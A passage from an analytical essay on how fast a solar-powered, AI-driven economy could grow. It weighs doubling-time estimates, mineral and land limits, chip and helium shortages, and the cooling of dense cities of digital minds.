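| Users beside the panels, with storage | 4.3 days | 7.3 days | 10 days |
| Users 1,000 km away, no storage | 12.3 days | 19 days | 23 days |
| Users 1,000 km away, with storage | 10.4 days | 13 days | 16 days |

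Materials would also spend time in transit or waiting between factories. Binder found that even with a 12-day delay at every link in the supply chain, the doubling time would stay between about ten days and a month.

The construction times look optimistic, since Binder's own example of fast building, Tesla's car factory in Shanghai, took 168 days. But even if every factory took that long to build, his equations would give a doubling time of about 32 days. He separately calculated that factories with as much equipment as today's would also give 32 days, before delays. Combining slow construction with today's amount of equipment would give roughly two months, still far less than the 17 months for present solar technology.

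Nobody has built such a system, and several parts of it are unproven. Two-layer perovskite cells are not yet in large-scale production. Moisture damages them, and a barrier one micrometre thick on each side would have to keep water out for a year. If a sturdier film took three times as much energy to make, the energy payback time would rise only from 10.4 to 14 days. The batteries rely on an iron-based catalyst that has lasted hundreds of hours in tests, compared with the 8,760 hours in a year. Binder's fallback is a simpler catalyst, which would reduce the battery's efficiency from 55% to about 50%.

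The factory estimates are harder to check. Binder used the AI model Claude to work out the lightest plant for each process and how long it would take to build. He then compared the ten most important with the nearest US industries. For the energy they handled, most needed between a sixth as much equipment as the US industry and the same amount. The transport fleet needed only a nineteenth as much, mainly because he assumed its vehicles would never stop working. An error in one of these estimates would matter little, but Binder may have missed the same practical difficulties in many of them.

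### How other estimates compare

Shulman reached a similar figure with a much shorter argument. In his 80,000 Hours interview, he cited studies in which thin-film panels in sunny deserts generate as much energy as was used to make them in about two-thirds of a year. He accepted that fast growth would make this worse, because a factory that could make panels for ten years would have to recover the energy used to build it much sooner. But he noted that solar panels had fallen from about $1,800 per watt in the 1950s to about $1, and he thought another improvement of roughly tenfold was plausible. He therefore estimated a doubling time of about one month.

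A tenfold improvement would indeed reduce the payback to 24 days and the shortest doubling time to 17 days, leaving some allowance for factories. The price history is weak evidence for such an improvement, though, because prices also fell as manufacturers saved on labour and built larger factories, so a tenfold fall in price need not mean a tenfold fall in the energy needed to make a panel. Binder's list of materials is better evidence because it shows where the energy savings would come from.

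Shulman's examples of organisms that copy themselves quickly include duckweed, which doubles in a couple of days, and cyanobacteria, which can double in as little as 12 hours. Binder agrees that these organisms show very fast copying is possible, but they do not generate electricity or send it across a continent. He calculates that even advanced nanotechnology would take weeks to double if it had to store power overnight and transmit it over long distances. If it could do everything locally, it might double in several days.

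Data centres' power use would have to double about 8.5 times to grow from 55 gigawatts to 20 terawatts, the amount humanity uses today. The table shows how long that would take at each pace.

| Basis | Doubling time | Time from 55 GW to 20 TW |
|---|---|---|
| All data centres, 2025 growth | 4.4 years | 38 years |
| AI data centres, 2025 growth | 1.7 years | 15 years |
| Binder, today's solar panels | 17 months | 12 years |
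| Binder, today's energy mix | 7 months | 5 years |
| Binder, minimal solar with today's factories | 32 days | 9 months |
| Shulman | 1 month | 8.5 months |
| Binder, minimal solar at 1,000 km with storage | 16 days | 4.5 months |

An economy could not jump straight to the last rows, since engineers would first have to develop the new panels, batteries and factories. *The Industrial Explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, Forethought) considers how quickly growth might accelerate, measured by the number of robots instead of the power supply. The world's stock of robots last took six years to double. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that fully automated factories using today's physical technology could double the stock in about a year.

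One of their two calculations starts from US manufacturing, which produces about half the value of its buildings and equipment each year. That implies a doubling time of two years, which they expect skilled AI management to shorten by a factor of two to four. The other starts from a robot that costs $100,000 and does $240,000 worth of work a year, so it pays for itself in five months. They lengthen this to between one and two years because rapid growth would require new factories that had to pay for themselves quickly, then shorten it to about a year because AI would replace the human labour that now goes into making robots.

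Davidson and Hadshar expect robots to become easier to make as factories gain experience. They mainly compare robots with the economy as a whole, where costs halve after about three doublings of output. If robots followed the same pattern and the stock took a year to double at first, it would be doubling about every three weeks after 12 doublings, or about five and a half years. Even if the stock could eventually double within weeks, the early doublings would take up most of the time.

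### Could chips take longer to copy than solar panels?

Digital minds need computers as well as electricity, and chips are much harder to make than plastic film or aluminium wire. Binder concedes that chips, robots and vehicles need long supply chains and that one of them might limit growth before energy does. Some readers of his work think the most advanced chips are the most likely obstacle. Chip factories are complex and take a long time to build, so extra money may not speed up construction enough to double chip production every year. One reader suggested that the shortage might appear only around the fourth doubling.

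Recent experience gives the objection some support. The IEA reports a shortage of the fast memory that AI chips need and expects it to last until at least the end of 2027. A single Dutch company, ASML, supplies the machines that print the most advanced chips.

Binder replies that chips make up a fairly small part of the equipment an economy needs to copy itself, and that if chip factories take longer to build, the economy can start more of them earlier. When he assumed that robots cost ten times as much and that replacing a worker took ten times as much computing, the economy still doubled in just over two years with factories running as they do today. But he acknowledges that he has not studied chipmaking in detail and that his tables might obscure the problem by grouping chipmaking into a broader industry.

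Shulman answers that chips are cheap compared with the work they could do. An NVIDIA H100 costs about $30,000, which a professional on $100 an hour earns in 300 hours. If one chip could replace such a person, buyers could pay several times today's price and still recover their money quickly. The extra revenue would help chipmakers expand. TSMC, the largest chipmaker, had factories and equipment worth about $100 billion in 2022 and revenue of about $70 billion, so replacing them would have taken all its revenue for 17 months. If it had sold the same number of chips at three times the price, it would have taken less than six months.

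That shows chipmakers could afford to expand quickly if their suppliers could deliver the equipment. Neither Binder nor Shulman has worked out how fast the makers of printing machines, lenses and pure chemicals could copy their own factories. If the chip industry took a year to double while solar power took a month, electricity would soon be plentiful. The number of digital minds could then grow only as fast as chip production, plus any gains from running more minds on each chip.

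## Would minerals or land run out first?

Factories need ore and solar panels need land, however quickly the factories can copy themselves. Both resources would last through the next few doublings of world power use. They would become scarce at roughly the same point, near 1 petawatt (PW), which is 1,000 terawatts or about fifty times present use. Around there, solar fields would start to displace farms and forests, and the copper and nickel deposits known today would soon be too small for Binder's solar design.

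### What happens as ore gets poorer

Mining companies dig the richest ore first. In 1900 copper ore contained about 2% copper on average, and today it contains about 0.5%, so each tonne of copper now requires four times as much rock, and therefore more trucks, crushers and electricity. Smelting costs no more than before, because mills first concentrate ore of any grade to about 30% copper.

Binder estimated how far these costs could rise, assuming that mining and milling cost twice as much when the ore grade halves. Nearly all the copper ever mined is still in use, so an economy twice as large as today's, built in the same way, would need about another 800 million tonnes, as much as people have mined in all of history. By then, miners would be digging ore with about 0.37% copper. For an economy five times as large, the ore would contain 0.25% copper, and each tonne of copper would take twice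 as much mining equipment as it does now. For one ten times as large, the ore would contain 0.15% copper, and each tonne of copper would take 3.3 times as much equipment as now.

For copper, nickel, lead and zinc combined, Binder expects mining to need two to three times as much equipment per tonne over the first several doublings, and for iron about one and a half times as much. In his model of the whole economy, this cuts the growth rate only from 0.79 to about 0.77 a year. Each doubling would take about eight days longer, but still under 11 months. The effect is small because mining makes up only about 4% of the supply chain behind new equipment, and the most important metal is iron, whose ores are plentiful and vary little in quality. Binder thinks even this is an overestimate, because he assumed that manufacturers never switch to cheaper materials.

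Copper may become much more expensive soon after that. The geologist Brian Skinner argued in 1976 that scarce metals occur in two forms. In rock with more than about 0.1% copper, the metal sits in separate mineral grains that a mill can sort from the rest. In ordinary rock, single copper atoms sit inside the crystals of other minerals, and freeing them requires breaking down the whole rock chemically. That would take an estimated 100 to 1,000 times as much energy.

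Binder's solar power system uses about 0.9 grams of copper per watt. Producing that copper today takes as much energy as the system generates in about nine hours. If the copper came from ordinary rock, the system would need between five weeks and a year to generate the energy. The economy could then still grow, but its power supply could no longer double every two weeks.

Oil would run short sooner. Binder estimates that growing the economy to four times its current size would use up most of the remaining oil, counting only the oil needed to make equipment and structures. Making today's equipment and structures took about 500 billion barrels, a third of all the oil used so far, and the remaining 1,500 billion would be enough for three more sets. When he also counts transport fuel and raw material for chemicals during construction, a single doubling takes 700 to 1,000 billion barrels, which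 leaves too little for a second.

Natural gas would last until the economy was eight to ten times its present size, and coal would last far longer, though burning that much would be catastrophic for the climate. One of Binder's readers pointed out that companies already make liquid fuel from both.

### Metals for a solar economy

Binder compared the amounts of material his solar power system needs with the reserves and resources that geologists report. Reserves are deposits worth mining at present, and resources also include known or likely deposits that are not. The table gives his figures in millions of tonnes for four levels of power. The last column shows how much solar power the reserves could support, calculated by dividing them by the amount needed per watt.

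| Element | 18 TW | 100 TW | 1 PW | 6 PW (all land) | Reserves | Resources | Reserves run out at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caesium | 0.06 | 0.31 | 3.1 | 18.3 | at most 0.19 | not listed | 60 TW |
| Iodine | 1.6 | 9.1 | 90.8 | 541 | 6.3 | at least 90,000 | 70 TW |
| Tin | 0.22 | 1.2 | 12.4 | 73.9 | 6.0 | not listed | 0.5 PW |
| Nickel | 4.7 | 25.9 | 259 | 1,546 | 140 | at least 350 | 0.5 PW |
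| Copper | 15.9 | 88.4 | 884 | 5,269 | 980 | 1,500 | 1.1 PW |
| Lead | 1.1 | 6.1 | 60.6 | 361 | 95 | at least 2,000 | 1.6 PW |
| Iron | 495 | 2,751 | 27,512 | 163,971 | 87,000 | at least 260,000 | 3.2 PW |
| Zinc | 0.38 | 2.1 | 21.0 | 125 | 240 | 1,900 | above 6 PW |
| Carbon | 67 | 374 | 3,741 | 22,294 | 1,000,000 | at least 7,500,000 | above 6 PW |

Caesium and iodine would run out first, at about three times today's power use. Iodine is available from seawater at a higher cost. Caesium is harder to obtain, but the design needs it only in the layers that absorb light, and Binder expects engineers could find a recipe without it. Nickel is a larger problem. Expanding solar power to about 1.4 PW would use up the listed nickel resources, mainly for the metal mesh inside the batteries. Nodules on one part of the Pacific seabed hold another 270 million tonnes, but as of 2025 nobody had mined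 them commercially.

According to Binder's figures, copper reserves would run out just above 1 PW and the listed resources near 1.7 PW, when solar panels would cover less than half the land. These figures do not support his claim that copper would begin to limit growth only once panels covered most of the land.

His conclusion is more reasonable if undiscovered copper counts. *Copper* (Flanagan, 2026), from the US Geological Survey (USGS), reports 1.5 billion tonnes in identified deposits, the figure Binder uses, and an estimated 3.5 billion in undiscovered ones. The total of 5.0 billion is only slightly less than the 5.3 billion in the table's column for all land. However, geologists only infer that the undiscovered deposits exist, and some may be too poor to mine.

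The record suggests that companies would find a good deal more copper. USGS (2026) describes reserves as a working inventory, since companies have little reason to pay for drilling that proves ore they will not need for decades. In 1970 the world's copper reserves were about 280 million tonnes. Miners have since produced 712 million tonnes, and reserves have grown to 980 million. The estimate of all copper resources, including undiscovered ones, has roughly tripled from 1.6 billion tonnes over the same period.

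These increases took half a century, though, and supply has responded slowly even to very strong demand. According to USGS, the world outside the United States produced 6,100 tonnes of lithium in 1994, and world output reached 290,000 tonnes in 2025, a doubling about every five and a half years. Robots could find deposits and open mines much faster, but nobody has shown that they could double output every few months.

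The table also leaves out the materials in everything that would use the electricity. Today's economy contains about 40 grams of copper for each watt of power it consumes, over forty times as much as Binder's solar power system needs per watt. If motors, wiring and buildings kept using copper at that rate, the economy would use up all 5.0 billion tonnes at about seven times its present size, long before it reached 1 PW, and further growth would depend on using other materials.

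### Substitutes, scrap and ordinary rock

Aluminium could replace copper in most electrical uses. Flanagan lists power cable and electrical equipment among the products in which it already does. An aluminium wire needs about 1.6 times the cross-section of a copper one to carry the same current, but weighs half as much. By Binder's figures, a kilogram of aluminium takes about twice as much energy to make as a kilogram of copper, so the two wires take nearly the same energy. Motors with aluminium windings are about 1.3 times as large. Aluminium makes up 8% of the Earth's crust, and refiners could get it from clay if they ran out of bauxite, the usual ore. Being able to switch to aluminium limits how much a copper shortage could cost.

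Other substitutions reduce performance more. The strongest permanent magnets contain rare-earth elements, and those used in hot motors also need a little dysprosium. Magnets made of ferrite, an iron compound, avoid both but store only about a tenth as much magnetic energy. The alternative is to mine 50 to 100 times as much rare-earth material as the dysprosium needed, and stockpile or discard the surplus. That would be wasteful but possible with cheap robotic labour.

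Recycling would help very little while the economy was growing quickly, because few machines would be wearing out compared with the number being built. If machines last ten years and production doubles every year, scrap could supply only about 0.1% of the metal for new ones. Heatmap makes a similar point about batteries and solar panels, whose longer service lives delay the recycling of their materials. Even in the slow-growing US economy, copper from discarded products met only about 7% of consumption in 2025, according to Flanagan, although scrap from factories supplied considerably more. Once growth stopped, scrap could provide most of the metal for replacement machines, so the economy would need little new ore.

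One of Binder's readers raised the harder case of gold and silver. He calculated that producing as much of them from common rock as the world now mines would cost more than the entire output of the world economy. This looks about right for gold, which makes up roughly four billionths of the crust. Matching a year's production of just over 3,000 tonnes would require about 800 billion tonnes of rock. If crushing and dissolving the rock cost $150 a tonne, the total would be around $120 trillion, close to the world economy's annual output.

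People would use less gold as the price rose. Most gold now goes into jewellery, coins and bars, and some of that could go to electronics manufacturers instead. But these manufacturers already use nearly 300 tonnes a year, and an industry a thousand times larger that used gold in the same way would need more each year than people have mined in all of history. Ordinary rock can supply aluminium and iron almost without limit, but engineers would have to design products that need far less gold.

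### Materials for chips

Computers contain very little material for the power they use. An NVIDIA H100 draws up to 700 watts, and its processor contains about eight square centimetres of silicon, which weighs around 1.5 grams. A petawatt of such processors would contain about 2 million tonnes of silicon, less than a hundredth of the mass of nickel in the batteries powering them. In *AI's Hidden Mineral Crisis*, Amoah, Brown and colleagues (2026) likewise expect AI to strain mineral supplies mainly through power infrastructure and electrical equipment, and also point to a lack of mineral-processing capacity.

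Silicon makes up more than a quarter of the Earth's crust, yet the United States added it to its list of critical minerals in November 2025. Such lists measure the risk that supply will fail, which can be high even for a common element if few plants can refine it. Chipmakers need extremely pure silicon, which takes energy and specialized factories to produce.

FP Analytics' *Artificial Intelligence and the Critical Minerals Crunch* (2025) also names gallium, germanium, indium, palladium, tantalum and high-purity alumina among the materials behind recent AI hardware. Gallium goes into fast communication chips and some power electronics. Schnebele (2026), in *Gallium*, estimates that the world produced 900 tonnes of new gallium in 2025, 99% of it in China. The world's bauxite contains over a million tonnes of gallium, more than a thousand years' supply at that rate. Aluminium producers mine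 about 450 million tonnes of bauxite a year, which contains an average of 50 parts per million of gallium. That amounts to around 22,000 tonnes of gallium, of which refiners recover about 4%.

China banned gallium exports to the United States in December 2024, then suspended the ban for one year in November 2025. The United States imported only about $15 million worth of the metal in 2025, so even a very expensive replacement plant would cost little compared with the size of the chip industry. The obstacles are the construction time and the risk that investors would lose their money if cheap Chinese gallium returned.

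Germanium, which manufacturers use in optical fibre and some chips, is a less certain case. *Germanium* (Tolcin, 2026) reports that China's exports of the metal fell by about 80% between the first nine months of 2023 and the same period of 2025, and that the European price rose from $3,150 to $5,380 per kilogram between January and October 2025. Germanium comes mainly from zinc ores and some coal, and few companies publish their reserves, so nobody can say with confidence how long it would last. Silicon or gallium arsenide can replace it in some electronics.

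Indium supply also depends heavily on China. USGS's *Indium* (2026) lists 760 tonnes of refined output in China and 180 in South Korea. The USGS expects AI to increase demand for indium phosphide, which is used to send and receive light through data-centre cables.

Demand for another metal limits the supply of each of these by-products. A fast-growing economy would use a great deal of aluminium, so it would have ample gallium to recover. In other cases, the by-product's concentration may be too low for recovery. Heatmap cites a copper and gold deposit with less than 20 parts per million of lithium, compared with 850 to 2,000 at planned US lithium mines.

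#### Helium

Chip factories use helium to carry heat away from silicon wafers, and in 2026 they faced a severe supply disruption. Qatar produced about a third of the world's helium until Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz during its war with Israel and the United States. St. John (2026) reports in *U.S. classes helium as a critical material for semiconductors* that Iranian strikes also damaged Qatari infrastructure and that Russia restricted its own helium exports in April.

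Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips, was badly exposed. *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that Taiwan bought nearly 88% of its imported rare gases from Qatar in 2025, up from 46% four years earlier. However, *US becomes top helium source for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan* (Wang, 2026) found that American suppliers had taken the lead in all three markets by July. Marketplace's *Can chip manufacturers find an alternative to helium?* (2026) found no cost-effective substitute, but a chemist interviewed for it in November had not heard of any plants closing. The memory manufacturer SK Hynix had said early in the war that it had enough stock.

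The shortage came from a blocked sea route, but helium could also become geologically scarce. Goodin (2026), in *Helium and Rare Gases*, puts world production at 190 million cubic metres a year and identified resources at about 40 billion, enough for two centuries at today's rate. Unlike a metal, helium escapes into the air after use. Chips, optical fibre and related uses account for 17% of helium use in the United States. If the share is similar worldwide, these industries would consume all the identified helium after doubling about ten times.

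Factories can delay a helium shortage by capturing and reusing the gas, and Goodin notes that closed recycling systems are becoming more common. Air also contains about five parts per million of helium. Extracting it would be expensive, but air-separation plants already produce neon, which is only three or four times as common in air as helium.

#### Memory and advanced chips

The most serious shortage in late 2026 is of memory chips, and it has little to do with minerals. Demand for the fast memory in AI systems has caused shortages in other industries (Howell 2026, *Beyond the Memory Cycle*). Samsung expects the shortage to be worse in 2027 than in 2026 and to last through 2028 (Chen 2026, *Samsung*). The chief executive of the memory company Team Group expects the worst to last until mid-2027 and thinks supply is unlikely to match demand before late 2028 (Herbst 2026, *Memory chip CEO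 warns 2027 shortage will be so bad*).

*Samsung, SK Hynix say memory crunch could drag on for years* (Wang, 2026) reports that both manufacturers expect years of shortages despite higher investment, because complex production methods slow the opening of new capacity. The companies also have reason to be cautious, as Howell warns that the new factories could eventually produce too much. Samsung is moving 60% to 70% of its capacity into binding multi-year contracts, which should reduce its losses if demand falls.

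One of Binder's readers suggested that an economy short of the most advanced chips could make many more chips with older methods, which do not need the scarce machines that print the finest patterns. This would relieve the shortage of chip factories, but older chips do less computing per watt, so each digital mind would need more electricity and a larger solar field.

### How much land would solar power take?

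At an average of 40 watts per square metre, Binder's panels would have to cover 500,000 square kilometres, about the area of Spain, to match today's world power use of 20 TW. Covering all 149 million square kilometres of land would yield about 6 PW. This is a slight overestimate, because it assumes Binder's 200 watts per square metre of sunlight everywhere, while the worldwide average at ground level is about 185.

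The losses between the panels and the users matter more. To make up for them, Binder's design needs about 50% more panels for each watt delivered around the clock 1,000 kilometres away. Supplying 20 TW would then take about 750,000 square kilometres, and all the land on Earth could deliver about 4 PW. Accounting for these losses also reduces the copper needed to cover all land from 5.3 billion tonnes to about 3.5 billion, which is within the USGS total, provided no other industry uses any.

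A digital mind that draws 400 watts needs 10 square metres of solar panels, or 15 with storage and long-distance transmission, which is far less than the nearly 6,000 square metres that farming uses per person. But if a mind required 10¹⁸ operations a second and ran on Binder's server, it would draw 400 kilowatts and need at least a hectare of panels.

Deserts and other barren ground cover roughly 28 million square kilometres. Covering all of it with solar panels would yield about 1.1 PW at the panels, or 0.75 PW after storage and transmission. Generating more would require pasture, cropland or forest. Binder's film lies flat on the ground, so plants couldn't grow under it as they can under raised panels. Even deserts have wildlife, inhabitants and legal owners, and some of the inhabitants and owners would refuse to have the land covered.

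Prices alone would probably not protect farmland. A hectare of Binder's panels would generate about 3.5 million kilowatt-hours a year. At five cents each, that is worth $175,000, while a hectare of wheat brings in at most a few thousand dollars. The electricity would be worth more than the wheat even at a tenth of that price. Food prices would rise as farmland disappeared, but people with low incomes might be unable to outbid data centres. The amount of land left for food and nature would depend heavily on property rights and regulation.

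The oceans cover about 360 million square kilometres and could add over 14 PW at the same output per square metre. Including them would multiply the available area by 3.4, a little under two doublings. Binder did not design a floating system, which would need floats, moorings and undersea cables and would have to withstand waves, storms and salt for a year. It would also block the light that feeds marine life. These problems would add materials and cost, but no physical law prevents people from covering a large part of the sea.

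Nuclear reactors could produce more power from much less land, so land limits solar power specifically. An economy with enough reactors could keep growing until it reached the limits on heat.

The computers would take up much less space than the solar field. A rack of next-generation AI hardware may draw 130 kilowatts and occupy about 2.5 square metres, including its share of the aisles. At that density, 20 TW of computers would fit on about 400 square kilometres in single-storey buildings. If cooling plant, roads and substations took ten times as much room, the total would still be less than a hundredth of the solar field. Builders could use even less land by stacking the computers in towers, provided they could remove the heat.

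## Can a dense city of computers be kept cool?

Racks drawing 20 TW would fit on about 400 square kilometres, but they would also release all their heat there. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson expects ems to pack together even more tightly, in a few dense, hot cities.

### Why ems would crowd together

According to figures Hanson has cited, doubling a city's population raises output per person by about 10%, but also raises the cost of traffic congestion per person by 34%. Ems could avoid most of the congestion. In a blog post, *Em City By Combo Auction*, Hanson imagines them meeting in virtual reality while the computers that run them stay in place and exchange signals.

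Signals between computers take time, and fast ems would notice the delay. An em running 1,000 times as fast as a human experiences a second in each millisecond. Light in an optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so this em would wait a subjective second for a reply from a colleague 100 kilometres away, but only a hundredth of a second if the colleague were one kilometre away. Ems who work together would therefore pay more to run on computers near each other. In the *Infrastructure* chapter of *The Age of Em*, Hanson expects high rents to make city centres taller and deeper, and to make denser computers worth buying even at a higher cost per operation. Temperatures and chemicals in these cities might be dangerous to people, who would have to stay out of most districts.

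The need for coolant affects where such cities could be built. Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, a review of the book, reports that Hanson expects em cities near the sea and closer to the poles, and suggests Norway for the first. In his blog post, air cools the outskirts, water cools the districts further in, and molten salt perhaps cools the centre.

### Branching pipes

A city's heat output grows with its volume, but coolant has to enter and leave through its surface. If a cube-shaped city doubles in width, it contains eight times as many computers but has only four times as much surface, so twice as much coolant has to pass through each square metre. A large city would overheat if coolant could not flow through its surface fast enough.

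Hanson (2013), in *A Future Of Pipes*, replied that branching pipes can solve this problem with modest increases in pipe space and water pressure. A main pipe brings cold water into the city and splits repeatedly, until fine channels run past every computer. A matching set of pipes collects the warm water and carries it out. When the city doubles in volume, it needs one more, larger size of pipe to connect its parts. According to Hanson, each new size takes up about the same share of the city as each smaller size. The pipes' total share of the volume therefore rises by a fixed amount with each doubling, in proportion to the logarithm of the volume. The pressure needed to push the water through rises in the same way.

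The economic gains from a city's size grow faster than the share of its space that cooling pipes take up. Economists often model a city's output as its volume of activity raised to a power slightly above one, and any such power eventually outgrows a logarithm. Suppose each doubling gave up another 1% of the city's volume to pipes and raised output per em by 10%, as in human cities. Growing from a building of 1,000 cubic metres to a city of one cubic kilometre takes 20 doublings, so pipes would take up another 20% of the space while output per em would rise nearly sevenfold. Hanson expects pipes to fill about half the city, for reasons that involve reversible computing, but gains of that size would outweigh this loss too.

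Hanson applies his rule to both smooth and turbulent flow, but in turbulent flow it cannot hold for cities of every size. A city twice as wide has to send twice as much water through each square metre of its surface, no matter how the pipes branch. Either the main pipes take up more of the surface or the water in them flows faster. In smooth flow, wider pipes have so much less friction that the extra speed needs little extra pressure. But flow in large pipes is turbulent, and the pressure needed rises roughly with the square of the speed.

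That limit is a long way off, though. In storeys four metres high, next-generation racks would draw about 13 kilowatts per cubic metre, so a cubic kilometre of them would draw 13 TW, about two-thirds of world power use. If the cooling water warmed by 10 °C and flowed at three metres a second, the inlets and outlets would cover only about 4% of the cube's sides and roof. For a cube ten kilometres wide, they would cover about 40%. But that city would draw 13,000 TW, more than twice what Binder's solar panels could generate on all the land on Earth, so the power supply would limit the city's size before the surface area did.

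### Finding enough cold water

Hanson's conclusion is conditional on the city having large reservoirs of cool air or water nearby. This condition is harder to meet than the geometric requirements.

A cubic metre of water absorbs about 42 megajoules when it warms by 10 °C, so removing 1 gigawatt of heat this way takes about 24 cubic metres of water a second, and removing 1 terawatt takes about 24,000. A city that used 1 terawatt could run 2.5 billion digital minds at 400 watts each. The table shows how much the city's heat would warm some large flows of water if it mixed evenly through them. The flows are rounded averages.

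| Flow of water | Cubic metres per second | Warming from 1 TW |
|---|---|---|
| Mississippi | 17,000 | 14 °C |
| Yangtze | 30,000 | 8 °C |
| Congo | 41,000 | 6 °C |
| Amazon | 200,000 | 1.2 °C |
| All the world's rivers | 1.2 million | 0.2 °C |
| Atlantic current along Norway's continental slope | 5 million | 0.05 °C |

Few rivers could cool a city of this size without becoming too warm for many of their fish. The sea could do it much more easily, which supports Hanson's choice of Norway. The city would take in about two cubic kilometres of seawater a day, along with the plankton and young fish living in it. This would require about a hundred intake tunnels, each ten metres across, and as many to return the water. The city would have to release the warm water well away from the intakes to avoid drawing it back in.

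Hanson has also extrapolated from the sizes of bands, villages and cities to em communities of about a trillion. Whether that many ems could share one city depends far more on the efficiency of their chips than on the plumbing. At 400 watts per em, they would use 400 TW and warm the whole Norwegian current by 19 °C. On the best conventional chips that physics seems to allow, at about 0.2 watts per em, they would use only 0.2 TW and warm it by about a hundredth of a degree.

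Air is a much poorer coolant than water, because a cubic metre of it absorbs about 3,500 times less heat for the same rise in temperature. Removing 1 TW with air that warms by 10 °C takes about 80 million cubic metres a second. For a wind of five metres a second to carry away that much heat from a city ten kilometres wide, all the air from the ground up to about 1.7 kilometres would have to warm by 10 °C. A real city would not depend on the wind alone, because hot air would rise and pull in more air from the sides, but the weather around it would be violent.

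Evaporating water removes nearly 60 times as much heat per litre as warming it by 10 °C. At a rate typical of data centres with cooling towers, a 1 TW city would evaporate about 340 cubic metres a second, less than a sixth of the flow of the Rhine. A large river could supply that, but the evaporated water would not return to the river. If all the vapour fell back as rain on a city of 100 square kilometres, the city would get about 29 centimetres a day.

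A city of that area could not shed its heat by radiation alone either. Spread over 100 square kilometres, 1 TW is 10 kilowatts per square metre. A surface at 30 °C radiates about 480 watts per square metre, and one at 100 °C radiates about 1,100. To radiate 10 kilowatts per square metre, the city's surface would have to reach about 375 °C, even ignoring sunlight. Moving air or water has to carry the heat to a much larger area.

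Ems could instead live further apart. Binder's panels would need about 25,000 square kilometres to generate 1 TW, a square nearly 160 kilometres on each side. If the computers stood among the panels, they would release about 40 watts of heat per square metre, 250 times less than in the dense city, and ordinary air cooling would be enough. A message across the square and back would take about 1.6 milliseconds. A mind running at human speed would not notice that delay, but to one running 1,000 times faster it would feel like 1.6 seconds. Cooling therefore makes it expensive for fast minds to live close together, but the same number of minds could still run elsewhere.

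### How data centres remove heat now

Most data centres still cool their computers with air. *FDTD Model of Noise Pollution from an AI Data Center* (2026) puts the share at 95%. According to *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026), air alone stops being practical above roughly 20 to 30 kilowatts per rack, a level that AI computers now commonly exceed. A 130-kilowatt rack would need about 11 cubic metres of air a second if the air warmed by 10 °C. That air would have to pass through the front of a typical rack at about nine metres a second. About three litres of water a second would remove the same heat with the same temperature rise.

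In a liquid-cooled rack, a metal plate with fine channels sits on top of each chip. Water flows through the channels and carries heat to an exchanger, where the heat passes into a separate loop of water without the two water supplies mixing. Pumps send the water in the second loop through pipes outdoors, either to a cooling tower, which sprays water over the pipes so that evaporation cools them, or to a dry cooler, which blows air over them as a car radiator does. If the weather is too warm for this, a chiller (in effect a large refrigerator) cools the water further.

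The first step, moving heat from the chip into the water, could be improved greatly. Zhang and colleagues cite a laboratory experiment in which water removed 3,000 watts per square centimetre, using less than one watt of pumping power per square centimetre. That is over thirty times the heat an NVIDIA H100 produces per square centimetre, and about half of what the Sun's surface gives off.

Zhang and colleagues also simulated cooling systems in the weather of 57 cities. Liquid cooling used 25% to 56% less energy than air cooling when water entered the racks at a typical 30 °C. Cooling, power distribution and lighting together add 7% to 8% to the computers' electricity use at a well-designed site that never needs its chillers. For the newest designs, the simulated figure is 3% to 4%. Cooling therefore uses little of the power supply today, as long as the surroundings can absorb the heat.

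#### Water use

Cooling towers save electricity but consume water. In the simulations, they evaporated between 0.38 and 2.63 litres per kilowatt-hour, with a median of 1.2. Cooling a digital mind that draws 400 watts would use about 12 litres a day at the median rate. The towers use the most water in the driest and hottest places, which are also attractive sites for solar power.

Operators can greatly reduce this water use. When Zhang and colleagues turned on the sprays only above 20 °C, the median fell to 0.37 litres, and when they waited until 30 °C it fell to 0.03. Dry coolers use no water. They need more electricity in hot weather, but in three-quarters of the study's combinations of climate and water temperature, they used slightly less energy than towers with the sprays always on, because the towers' spray pumps run constantly.

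Power stations consume water too. *Environmental and Economic Implications of Artificial Intelligence Data Centers* (Bolaños-Zuñiga and Lamadrid, 2026) adds this to the water used for cooling. A liquid-cooled site that relies mainly on dry coolers uses 0.17 litres per kilowatt-hour if its electricity comes from solar panels, 1.31 if it comes from gas and 2.34 if it comes from coal. A solar-powered site with water-cooled chillers uses 1.79. A solar-powered economy could therefore cool its computers with very little fresh water if it used dry coolers and spread the computers out enough for the air to carry off the heat.

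### Warming around data centres

The best measurements of local warming come from Phoenix. Arizona State University's *Turning down the heat from data centers* (2026) describes how researchers drove cars with temperature sensors around four data centres of 36 to 169 megawatts between June and October 2025, measuring the air upwind and downwind at the same time. The downwind air was 0.7 to 0.9 °C warmer on average and 2.2 °C warmer at most, and they could detect the difference about half a kilometre from the site. The cooling equipment discharged air 8 to 14 °C warmer than its surroundings.

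Marinoni, Cambria and colleagues (2026) reported a much wider effect in *The data heat island effect*, which used satellite data to compare land temperatures before and after data centres opened at more than 6,000 places outside dense cities. They found an average rise of about 2 °C at the sites and 1 °C as far as 4.5 kilometres away, and estimated that over 340 million people could be affected.

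The blogger Andy Masley objects that the satellite probably detected new roofs and car parks. These can be about 20 °C hotter than grass on a sunny day, so if they covered a tenth of a satellite pixel, the pixel's average temperature would rise by 2 °C even if the computers were switched off. He also checked whether waste heat could explain the result. A 100-megawatt data centre releases 12.5 watts per square metre when its heat is spread over a circle 1.6 kilometres in radius. Keeping the ground in that circle 1.5 °C warmer, as the study reported, would take at least 15 watts per square metre. Since most of the heat rises or blows away, he expects a warming of only 0.02 to 0.05 °C.

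Masley says he cannot fully explain why the temperature jumped just when the sites opened. But operators usually install servers over months or years, so waste heat should have raised the temperature gradually. His explanation is more convincing than the study's, especially for the warming several kilometres away. The Phoenix measurements are better evidence because they compare air on both sides of a site at the same time, although some of that warming could come from hot roofs and paving.

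These sites all release far less heat than a dense em city would. One of the larger projects that Bolaños-Zuñiga and Lamadrid list is a campus in Ohio with 10 gigawatts of planned generation on about 15 square kilometres. If computers there used all of that power, they would release about 670 watts of heat per square metre. The 1 TW city would release 15 times as much from each square metre and 100 times as much in total, so the small effects measured in Phoenix are weak evidence about the climate downwind of it.

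### Running chips hotter

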